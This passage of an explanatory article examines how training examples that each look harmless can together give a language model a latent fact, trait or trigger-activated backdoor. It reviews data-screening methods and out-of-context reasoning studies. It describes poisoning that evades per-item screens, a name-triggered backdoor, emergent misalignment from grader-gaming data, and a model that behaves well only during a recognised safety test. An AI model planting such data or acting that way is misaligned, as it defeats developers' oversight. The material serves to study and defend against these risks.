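# When harmless training examples add up to a harmful model

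## What does it mean for harmless examples to add up to harm?

A large language model is a program that produces text and learns nearly all of its abilities from examples. Developers gather billions of these examples from websites, books, code repositories and the output of other models, and before training they remove material they consider harmful or worthless. Most of this screening deals with one example at a time, but the finished model depends on the whole collection. Researchers have found collections in which every example looks acceptable but which still give a model a fact, a habit or a hidden behaviour that its developers would have wanted to keep out.

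### How a model learns from its examples

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A number called the loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss.

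The first and longest stage is pretraining, on a large body of text. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, roughly a third from English web pages, a third from code and a quarter from science and mathematics. Only 13.7 trillion of those tokens were unique, so much of the text was used more than once. Fine-tuning comes later, uses much less data and shapes how the model behaves. In the usual procedure, described in OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the developer writes or collects prompts, pairs each with the desired output, trains the model further on these pairs and evaluates the result. A training example is one document in pretraining, or one prompt with its response in fine-tuning.

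In both stages the training program takes the examples in batches. For each example it calculates a gradient: a list showing, for every weight, how fast the loss on that example would rise if the weight went up slightly. The program averages the gradients over the batch and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way. In its simplest form the update is

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ)

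where θ stands for the weights, η for the size of the step, B for the number of examples in the batch and ℓ(xᵢ; θ) for the loss on example i. The sum runs over all B examples.

Reflection AI packed Beam's training text into sequences of 16,384 tokens. The first 3,547 updates used 178.53 billion tokens, or about 50 million tokens (some 3,000 sequences) per update, so a single document has very little effect on any one update. Averaging over the batch largely cancels opposing changes to a weight but preserves a change that the examples share, even if it is slight in each.

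Batches also affect one another. Beam's optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) keeps a running average of past gradients, in which each batch's share shrinks by a tenth at every further step. More importantly, an example's gradient depends on the model's current weights, which all the earlier examples have shaped. The same document can therefore change a model in different ways, depending on what else the model has learned from.

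### How developers screen data today

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and grouped the methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight kinds. Several of these use a classifier, a program trained on labelled samples to sort texts into categories. The examples in the table are language models (BERT, GPT-3, BLOOM, Gemini) and collections of training text (OpenWebText, the Pile, C4, RefinedWeb).

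| Kind of filter | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Developers take text only from collections that researchers already trust | BERT learned from Wikipedia and a corpus of books, with no further checks |
| Document seeding | A simple rule picks out documents on the web | OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times |
| Quality-based | A classifier removes documents that differ too much from a set of good ones | For GPT-3 the good set came from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books |
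| Toxicity classifier | A classifier flags text that is probably hateful or obscene | The makers of the Pile used a profanity detector |
| Rule-based | A program flags any sentence with a word from a list | C4 |
| URL blacklist | A program drops everything from listed websites | RefinedWeb |
| Human in the loop | People take part in building the dataset | For BLOOM, language researchers met to draw up a list of websites worth collecting |
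| Safety policy | The developer applies its own standards | Gemini's developers say that they filter according to their policies |

The survey covers models up to about 2024, and its list omits deduplication and scoring by an LLM judge, a language model that rates texts against a written standard. Both methods now matter a great deal, and Reflection AI used both. It started from 245 billion web pages and removed exact copies by comparing short fingerprints of the text, which left 97 billion documents. The English and technical part of this pool held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies cut it to 52.7 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. Running a large model over every page would take a great deal of compute, so an LLM judge labelled several hundred thousand English web pages as worth keeping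 or not, and a small classifier trained on these labels scored the rest.

Those steps sort mainly for quality, but other pipelines add a step that checks for harm. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model with 20.7 trillion tokens of pretraining data, describes blocking known malicious websites and using a separate classifier for content that the developer's policy prohibits. For the Portuguese models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), an LLM judge rated documents for toxicity as well as educational value. In a baseline from *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a language model scores every document in the training set from 0 (fully safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), assigning the highest level whose description fits.

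The largest companies disclose much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions quality and safety filtering and the removal of duplicates, and says that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, fingerprint matching against known material, and classifiers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which names "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Stranisci and Hardmeier had already noticed this trend in their 55 reports, where a period of fairly open documentation was followed by newer reports that describe filters in very general terms. Outsiders can therefore tell what kinds of filter the big developers use, but very little about how strict the filters are or how well they work.

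Fine-tuning data goes through similar checks. In early 2025 documentation for its Azure cloud service, Microsoft said that it automatically evaluates customers' training data and stops the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. It also tests the resulting model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

Nearly all of these methods are per-item screening, in which each training example is kept or removed on the basis of that example alone. A website blacklist uses only the address. Duplicate removal compares examples with one another, but only to find out whether they are the same. Microsoft's test of the finished model is an exception because it measures the effect of the whole set, although it can only find behaviours that the test prompts happen to bring out. Reflection AI also judged its data partly as a whole. Before accepting a change to the data mixture,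 it trained a series of smaller models on the new mixture and compared them with earlier ones, looking for lower loss from the same amount of computing and no damage to stability or later test scores. Judging a dataset by the model it produces is therefore well established, at least for assessing how capable the model will be.

### The definition and its three forms

Harmless examples add up to harm when a reasonable reviewer would pass every example in a training set, but a model trained on that set does or knows something the same reviewer would have blocked. The reviewer reads each example attentively and knows the usual kinds of harmful content, but has no special knowledge of how the dataset was made. The set must also cause the harm, which researchers establish by comparing the trained model, usually with the same model before that training or with a model trained on a different set.

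This can happen in three ways.

- Examples can jointly imply a fact that none of them states (a latent fact), much as the distances from an unnamed city to several well-known ones settle which city it is.
- Examples can each push the model slightly towards a trait, as in subliminal learning, where a model takes on a trait of another model by training on outputs that do not mention or show it.
- Examples can have an effect that depends on what else is in the set, so that the same items do almost nothing in one collection and a great deal in another.

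The last of these is the least intuitive, and the evidence for it is recent. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the responses that were plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists alone, never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 that the model had produced without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user. After training on the mixture, the model answered 72% of test questions in German when the prompt contained the name Michael, and none when it did not. This behaviour is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when a particular trigger is present, in this case the name.

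German is harmless and serves here as a trait that is easy to measure. Someone reading the 5,000 lists would notice nothing wrong, and even someone suspicious enough to train a model on them and test it would have found nothing. The experiment is also an example of subliminal learning, so the three forms can overlap.

Some experiments in this area don't strictly meet the definition. In another part of the same work, Clarke and colleagues used examples in which an assistant games the criterion for grading its answer instead of doing the task properly. The resulting model was misaligned more broadly than anything in its data, but a strict reviewer might well have rejected the examples. How surprising such a result is depends on how much the reviewer is expected to catch, which varies from study to study.

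The natural alternative to screening examples one by one is a dataset-level audit, which examines the whole dataset for what a model would learn from it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes one version, in which an LLM judge receives a full dataset and has to predict how fine-tuning on it would change a model, including its responses to prompts unrelated to the data.

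### Data that is visibly bad but rare

Harmful examples that get past a screen are a different problem, though easy to confuse with this one. Suppose a few pages among billions on the web give working instructions for a weapon. Anyone who read one of those pages would see the harm and remove it, so the screen has made an error if it lets one through. Even a good screen makes many such errors at this scale. In a pool of 97 billion documents, if one in a million were dangerous and the screen caught 99% of those, about 970 would remain.

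Real screens are much worse than that. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several on the same web text and found that they disagreed widely. Of the sentences that one common toxicity classifier flagged, a second flagged only 35.8%. A quality filter modelled on Wikipedia removed about 15% of the text but kept more than 90% of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful. Screens also flag harmless text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had put in its most severe category. The audit confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% benign, including safety data sheets, source code and website ownership records.

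A better classifier, a second reading or a stricter threshold could address these serious weaknesses, but none of them would help with the number lists. A screen that judged each example perfectly on its own would catch every weapon recipe in the pool and still pass all 5,000 lists, because nothing is wrong with any of them. Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of examples to change what a model learns. An attacker may plant a few openly bad examples and hope the screen misses them, or plant examples that would pass any inspection.

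### An older precedent

The idea that acceptable items can make an unacceptable whole is older than AI. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), on US national security secrets, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that merits secrecy and that they do not reveal separately. An earlier order had the same rule, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to it. The rule fits latent facts well, because an official can see the connection by reading the items together. It would not cover the number lists, because a reader learns no more from them together than separately.

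## Why can a screen that reads one item at a time miss it?

A per-item screen is a function s(x) that returns "keep" or "remove" for an example x, whatever else the dataset contains. But the harm depends on the whole dataset D and on the model M that training starts from. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) frames the problem of predicting such harm as one of building an estimator Ψ(D, M), which takes the complete training set and the base model and returns how likely unwanted behaviour is after training. For some datasets, separate verdicts on each x cannot replace a verdict on D and M together, however good s is.

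### The argument

Suppose two datasets, one harmful and one harmless, contain the same distinct examples and differ only in how often each one appears. Because the function s judges each example on its own, it gives that example the same verdict in both sets. It therefore removes the same kinds of example from both, and if it keeps everything in the harmless set, it also keeps everything in the harmful one. A better classifier doesn't help, because this is true of every function of a single example, including the judgement of a perfect human reader.

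*Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of whether language models can infer facts scattered across their training data, includes two versions of a coin-flip dataset. Each training example is a few lines of Python code and their output, showing the result of one flip of one of four imaginary coins. There are 15 ways of writing the code, four coins and two outcomes, which makes 120 distinct examples. In one version, one coin lands heads 80% of the time, another lands tails 80% of the time, and two are fair. In the other, the two 80% rates are 70%. Both versions have 6,000 rows made from the same 120 examples, so a screen that reads one item at a time gives each example the same verdict in both.

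Sometimes the harm depends on which examples appear together. In another task from the same work, three hidden variables are each 0 or 1, and the examples give sums of them as odd or even. Suppose the value of X1 is the secret, and one example gives X1 + X2 + X3 as odd. Four of the eight possible combinations fit, and X1 is 1 in two of them, so a reader who was undecided about X1 still is. Another example gives X2 + X3 as even, which alone reveals nothing about X1. Together, the two examples show that X1 is 1. If a screen that reads one item at a time leaves datasets with only one of these examples intact, it will also keep both when they appear together.

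Similarly, the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used have no effect in one training set but create a backdoor in another. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* warns its LLM judge that "a dataset can train the behavior without directly showing it, and vice versa."

### A biased coin, flip by flip

The coins make it possible to calculate how little each example gives away. Suppose the developer wants to keep a model from learning that a coin has P(heads) = 0.8, when the alternative is 0.7. A reader starts with even odds between the two. By Bayes' rule, each flip multiplies the odds by the probability of that outcome under 0.8 divided by its probability under 0.7. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

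- a head adds ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.134 to the log odds
- a tail adds ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.405

One head raises the probability of the 0.8 coin from 50% to 53%, and one tail lowers it to 40%. If the coin really is the 0.8 one, the average gain per flip is

0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.026

Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to log odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, and dividing that by 0.026 gives about 85 flips. A typical run of 85 flips, with 68 heads and 17 tails, raises the odds to roughly 9 to 1, although no single flip is enough to identify the coin.

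That figure describes an average run, and individual runs vary a lot. Over 85 flips, the log odds have a standard deviation of about 2.0, nearly as large as the expected total. Someone who named the likelier coin at that point would be wrong about one time in seven. *Connecting the Dots* calculates that choosing correctly 90% of the time takes 122 flips, and 95% takes 200.

The training sets had 1,500 flips of each coin, far more than an ideal reasoner needs. A screen that removed nine in ten at random would leave about 150, still enough for 90% accuracy, because random removal barely changes the proportion of heads. Removing every tail would hide the bias, but the model would then learn that the coin always lands heads. Removing every flip would work, but it would also remove everything the model could learn about coins from the harmless dataset. Real models learn less from the flips than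 an ideal reasoner would, though the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in the study did learn part of the difference between the coins.

### What a stricter screen costs

The examples that carry a trait usually differ at least slightly from the rest, so a screen can give each example a suspicion score and remove everything above a threshold. Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 examples, of which 1,000 carry an unwanted trait. Suppose also that the harmless examples' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the carriers' scores have the same spread around an average of 2.

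| Remove scores above | Carriers removed | Carriers left | Harmless examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 159 | 841 | 1,349 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 22,727 |
| 1 | 841 | 159 | 158,497 |
| 0 | 977 | 23 | 499,500 |

Setting the screen to remove half the carriers also removes about 2% of the harmless data, and setting it to remove nearly all the carriers also removes half the harmless data. This loss rises steeply because carriers are rare. Even at the strictest setting, the screen removes about 500 harmless examples for every carrier.

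Counting the flags is far more informative. With a threshold of 3, a clean dataset of this size would produce about 1,350 flags, with a standard deviation of 37. The contaminated dataset produces about 1,510, which is more than four standard deviations higher. An auditor could be almost certain that the dataset has a problem, even though nine in ten flagged examples are harmless and most carriers are not flagged.

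Statisticians have a theory of this gap. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, considered n scores of which a small fraction, n^(−β), are shifted upwards by √(2r ln n), so β measures how rare the shifted scores are and r measures how large the shift is. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, a test on the whole collection becomes reliable as n grows if r is above β − 1/2, and no test beats guessing if r is below it. Picking out the individual shifted scores requires a much larger shift. When r is between β − 1/2 and β, the scores are in a region that Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, call "Not Recoverable but Detectable", where any method of selecting the shifted scores makes about as many mistakes as there are shifted scores. Donoho and Jin simulated a case very close to the invented one, with a million scores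 and a thousand of them shifted by 2.04, which puts it well inside this region (β = 0.5 and r = 0.15).

The theory assumes that the auditor knows how harmless scores are distributed. Donoho and Jin retell the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who is proud of 11 significant results out of 250 tests, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. A count of flags is likewise meaningless unless the auditor knows how many to expect from clean data, and nobody has a copy of the web that is known to be clean. In the invented example, a 12% error in the expected count would be enough to hide the contamination, or to suggest it where there was none.

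Filters in use vary widely in what they discard. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of them on web text that mentions people. The toxicity classifiers removed under 1% of the mentions, the word lists up to 4.2%, and the quality filters between 11% and 45%. The losses also differed between groups, with one word list removing 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how a filter's strictness affects the trained model. They filtered medical text out of pretraining data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and varied the threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Stricter filters weakened the models' grasp of medicine more, but also made them worse at everything else.

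Making a filter stricter can also bring little further improvement. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators on data from which they had removed every picture that a safety classifier flagged. On a set of prompts that mostly tried to elicit unsafe pictures, 16.6% of the output was still unsafe. They then kept only the pictures that four different classifiers all passed, which discarded another 14.7% of the data but lowered the unsafe share only to 13.6%. Missed pictures are unlikely to explain so much unsafe output, since at least two of the three additional classifiers objected to just 1% of the original pool. Friedrich and colleagues point to the generator's ability to compose unsafe scenes from individually safe pictures, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The component that interprets the prompt had already been trained on other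 data, and replacing it with a safer version cut the unsafe share from 16.6% to 9.6%, so some of the problem came from outside the screened pictures.

### Where the argument fails

The strict form of the argument applies only when a harmful and a harmless dataset contain the same examples, which is rare outside experiments. Most of the data known to make models misbehave looks bad even when each example is read alone. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) is about emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. WildGuard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, labelled the paper's bad-advice examples "unsafe", so an ordinary per-item screen could have caught them before training.

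The argument also depends on what counts as one item. If a single document listed 200 flips of the same coin, a careful reader could count the heads and see the bias. Judging larger units, such as a whole website or everything one contributor submitted, therefore catches some of what a screen misses when the evidence is scattered. For other material, a smaller unit works better. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from English documents that contained a few French phrases. Removing whole documents to eliminate such fragments discards a lot of good text. In their experiments, filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, and harmed biology ability less.

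More importantly, a developer who can't tell two datasets apart may still be able to prevent the harm. If they know which subject is dangerous, they can remove everything that touches on it, including the indirect evidence, and accept the loss. This works for the coins, but not for the number lists, which have no visible connection with the trait they pass on, or for a danger nobody has thought of. Removing the indirect evidence is also unattractive when it is ordinary science that the model needs for other purposes.

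Finally, the model must be able to combine the evidence. Clues that together imply a secret do no harm if training never leads the model to combine them, so we can't tell from the logic alone how large the risk is in practice.

### The case for screening one item at a time

Screening examples one at a time takes far less compute than examining combinations. The work grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a developer can split it among as many machines as are available. Running Rathi and Radford's token classifier, built on a model with 224 million parameters, took a small fraction of the pretraining compute. A million documents, by contrast, form about 500 billion pairs. Even checking every pair could miss a pattern that appears only across many documents, just as looking at coin flips two at a time would not reveal the coin's bias, which takes a hundred or more flips.

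Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can make a good filter if the developer sets it to remove aggressively and trains a large enough model. The filter removes nearly all of the unwanted material and only part of the rest, and a large model can learn what it needs from what remains. In their experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse at larger sizes if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through.

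The loss of quality can also be small when the unwanted material is distinctive. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable drop in image quality after removing unsafe pictures from the training data. The generator trained on the filtered data produced about a third less unsafe output in response to adversarial prompts than one whose training data was 5% unsafe.

The best reason to screen is that a direct statement conveys a fact far more efficiently than indirect evidence does. One sentence giving the coin's bias as 80% tells a reader more than 122 flips do. Once a screen has removed that sentence, the model needs a hundred or more separate pieces of evidence to survive the screen, and training has to combine them correctly. Someone planting the information on purpose would have to place all those examples instead of one.

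## Can a model work out a fact that no training document states?

Researchers have tested whether training leads a model to combine scattered clues by fine-tuning models on examples that jointly imply a fact, then asking about the fact with none of the examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered correctly, although the datasets suited the task and the results were erratic. Models of the same period failed almost completely at chaining together two facts from separate documents, which looks easier.

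### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) introduced out-of-context reasoning in *Taken out of context*, borrowing the term "out-of-context" from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. A model reasons out of context when it uses something from its training data that the prompt hints at but doesn't contain. Berglund and colleagues were concerned that a model trained on papers about a particular safety test might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasted.

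Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then gave the model a question and a chatbot's name, and checked whether it replied as that chatbot would. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise in the scoring. When they trained it on 300 different wordings of each description instead, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", it succeeded 17% of the time. Removing duplicates from the training data would probably not have prevented this, because it catches copies but not new wordings of the same fact.

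Such knowledge can also change what a model learns in later training. Berglund and colleagues next trained LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from Meta, by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training favours the high-scoring ones. A positive film review scored up to 1 point, and any reply in German got a bonus of 10. The prompt was in English and mentioned Pangolin but not German. After 500 updates, a model that had already trained on the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88% of the time. A control model, whose earlier data lacked only those descriptions, never found the bonus.

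In both experiments, some document states the crucial fact, so a screen for that fact could remove the document. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a latent fact. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and for some of the chatbots, other examples showed which description was right. No document said which source to trust. When TechNews was right three times out of four, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version for 92% of the chatbots without such examples.

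### Leaving the fact out

*Connecting the Dots*, the study behind the coins and hidden variables discussed earlier, tested this ability systematically. Its researchers call it inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to infer a latent fact from many examples and then use it without having them in the prompt. Each of their tasks starts with a latent value z. One procedure, φ_T, uses z to generate the training documents D, and another, φ_E, uses it to generate the evaluation questions Q:

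D = {d₁, …, dₙ} ~ φ_T(z)  and  Q ~ φ_E(z)

The model trains on the documents D, then answers the questions Q with nothing from D in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. The questions look quite different from the training documents, and the model can do well on them only if it has learned the unstated fact z.

In the Locations task, z is the identity of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) that appear only under code names such as "City 50337". Each training example gives the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place. Each coded city is compared with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away so that no example reveals the answer by naming a close neighbour. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model couldn't match it to one it had memorised. With several wordings of each question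 and a few comparisons between coded cities, the dataset had 5,045 examples per city and 25,225 in all.

They fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models on such data. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. The models could also use the answer. When given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they put 57% of their probability on the dish eaten in the coded city.

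The other four tasks vary what is hidden and how much of it one example reveals.

| Task | Latent fact | One training example | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which real city a code name stands for | The distance from the coded city to Sydney | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | How strongly a coin favours heads or tails | The result of one flip | The answers revealed the right bias for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models |
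| Functions | The rule behind a coded function, such as x − 1 | One input and its output | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions at least some of the time |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five functions produced the data | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the function | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | The values of eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of several variables is odd or even | GPT-3.5 put about 80% probability on the correct values |

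When asked whether a coin's bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, including those trained on a 0.7 coin. But the models trained on a 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly, and by comparing the strength of the preference, the researchers could identify the training coin for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The weights clearly encoded the difference, although a single answer from one model was a poor guide to it. The models also exaggerated the biases. When they predicted flips, they treated the 0.8 coin as landing heads about 97% of the time and the 0.7 coin about 82%.

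### Ruling out lucky guesses

A model asked to name an unknown city might say "Paris" because Paris is famous. To allow for this, the researchers measured a baseline, which was how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. In the Functions task, a model that picked one of the 19 functions at random would score 1 in 19 on this baseline. For the multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning.

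The fine-tuned models beat the baselines in all five tasks, though not on every question. GPT-3.5 could identify which way a coin was biased but could not distinguish a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 could do both, and it outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage came from using what it had learned.

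The researchers also tried putting the training examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 then failed to beat the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, and on the two function tasks it did worse than after fine-tuning. The comparison is uneven, because a prompt held at most 200 examples and fine-tuning used thousands. Still, going from 10 examples to 200 barely helped. This suggests that the model combines the examples during training, rather than recalling them and reasoning about them when questioned. It also means that testing a model with a sample of a dataset in the prompt could badly underestimate what the same model would learn by training on the dataset.

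### A parity example in full

The earlier case had three hidden variables, each 0 or 1, and two training examples that together gave away X1. Adding a third example shows how much depends on which ones appear together. Counting an odd sum as 1 and an even sum as 0 (arithmetic modulo 2), the examples are:

- X1 + X2 = 1
- X2 + X3 = 0
- X1 + X2 + X3 = 1

Three variables have eight possible combinations of values.

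| X1, X2, X3 | Fits X1 + X2 = 1 | Fits X2 + X3 = 0 | Fits X1 + X2 + X3 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | no | no | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | no | yes | yes |

Each example fits four combinations, and X1 is 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two, so no single example gives any information about X1. Pairing the equation for X1 + X2 with either of the others still leaves two combinations with different values of X1. Only the remaining pair determines X1, because subtracting X2 + X3 = 0 from X1 + X2 + X3 = 1 gives X1 = 1. The equation for X1 + X2 then gives X2 = 0, and X2 + X3 = 0 gives X3 = 0, so the three examples together fit only one row of the table.

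The actual task had eight variables, giving 256 possible combinations of values, and used 32,000 training examples. Guessing would put 50% probability on each correct value, and GPT-3.5 averaged about 80%. The researchers repeated the task on two sizes of Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, and both beat the baseline. The smaller one did better than the larger one when asked directly for a variable's value.

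The parity result is less clear-cut than it looks, because some training examples are enough on their own to work out a variable's value. Each sum had four, five or six terms, and the same variable could appear more than once. Two copies of a variable always add up to an even number, so A + B + B + C + C is odd exactly when A is 1. If the three lengths were equally common, about 6% of the examples reduce to a single variable in this way, and the model may have learned partly from those. Locations is a stronger test in this respect, since one rough distance leaves a wide ring of possible places on the map.

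### Pushing a code name towards a concept

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) investigated how training on distances could teach Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, about food. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds something to them. The researchers recorded what the add-on contributed to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 contributions lay almost along a single line. The add-on was therefore behaving much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its output towards some concept.

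They then trained a steering vector directly, without the add-on. In the Locations and Functions tasks, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. The vector worked at least as well as the add-on, except in a task with a backdoor, where both failed the test.

Wang and colleagues' "fuzzy hypothesis" is that the model already has a representation of the hidden concept and uses it for many purposes. Gemma, for example, can answer questions about Tokyo's location, food and language because it has a representation of Tokyo. If fine-tuning moves a code name towards that representation, the model gets better at both predicting distances and answering questions about food. This also fits the way training averages gradients. Examples about Sydney, Cairo and Lima differ, but they all push the code name towards Tokyo, so that change remains after averaging. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions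 for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same account to models that can describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning.

The learned vectors pointed in very different directions from the obvious candidate, which is the activations for "London" minus those for the code that stands for London. Repeated runs also gave different vectors. For a model that had learned to make safe choices, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering", so an inspector could have guessed its meaning. The vectors for cities and functions were not close to any words that hinted at their meaning.

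If the hypothesis is right, a model should learn a latent fact more easily when it involves something the model learned well in pretraining. *Connecting the Dots* offers a little evidence for this. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers attributed this to a bias toward famous cities from pretraining, so they chose five famous cities for the experiment. A latent fact that matches no concept the model already has would presumably be even harder to learn.

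### Filling in a missing fact

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied a related case, in which a model learns a link between two facts from examples of a few people and extends it to others. They invented people and divided them into five groups, whose members shared, for example, a city and a language. The training data gave both facts for a fifth of the people and only the city for the rest. The researchers then tested whether the model would supply the missing languages.

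Huang and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned the link almost perfectly when it was true, as with Paris and French. They also learned false or arbitrary links, such as one between the country people live in and the programming language they use. The results were scored by the position of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top. True links scored between 0.00 and 0.13, and 18 of the 20 results for false or arbitrary links scored between 0.15 and 2.10. A model that put the right kind of answer first, but in random order, would score 2, so some of these results are strong and others show hardly any learning. Four people per group with both facts could be enough for a model to learn a link.

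Their explanation is about which solution training tends to reach when several fit the data. A small table illustrates the principle, where 1 marks a fact in the training data and x marks the fact that no example states.

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The nuclear norm of a table of numbers is the sum of its singular values, and it tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole table. Here it equals

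√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, when x = 0. It reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where Raul's row repeats Alice's. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore fills the gap with "Raul speaks French". Minimizing the sum of squares, 3 + x², would leave x at 0.

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent has the first preference in a very small transformer (the type of network behind language models) with one layer and two of its weight matrices kept separate. This model could fill in the missing facts. When they merged the two matrices into one, it could not, even though the merged version can in principle express the same solutions. Large models are far more complicated, so the proof shows only how this could happen in them.

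The calculation doesn't depend on whether living in Paris causes people to speak French. The same tendency would produce "Raul codes in Java" if the other Parisians in the data coded in Java. A dataset can therefore give a model false latent beliefs even if every statement in it is true, and a screen that checked each statement for accuracy would then remove nothing.

### Erratic results in favourable conditions

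Results within a single task could differ for no obvious reason. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 gave a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of learning x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run with larger numbers, it learned x + 883. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including chance and the randomly chosen code names, some of which seem to have misled the model.

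The fine-tuning method also matters. When Wang and colleagues let LoRA change every layer of Gemma, the model scored near zero on the Locations and Functions tests. It succeeded only when they limited the changes to a single well-chosen layer, which they think prevented overfitting. A developer who used the first method would have seen no sign of the latent fact.

The datasets also made the task much easier. Each coded city had thousands of examples, all using the same code name. Each example began with an instruction describing a company that gives cities code numbers, which indicated that the code stood for a real city. In ordinary training data, the evidence for a hidden fact would appear under many names, among a vast number of unrelated documents. The researchers tried to do without names in the Mixture of Functions task, which produced some of their weakest results. In 2024 they judged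 that the models of the time were unlikely to show the ability where it would matter for safety, though they noted that the greater variety of pretraining data might help as well as hinder.

People are also poor at predicting which implication a model will draw from its training data. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, each on about 100 answers to a question about its favourite sports team. One copy always named teams from the American South, and the other named teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers moved away from the original model's, but in similar ways and without a clear lean in either direction. Both also became less coherent, and training on firm opinions of any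 kind may have made them more likely to express opinions. A person would easily notice the region each set of teams shared, but it does not seem to have determined what either model learned about politics.

### Two facts from separate documents

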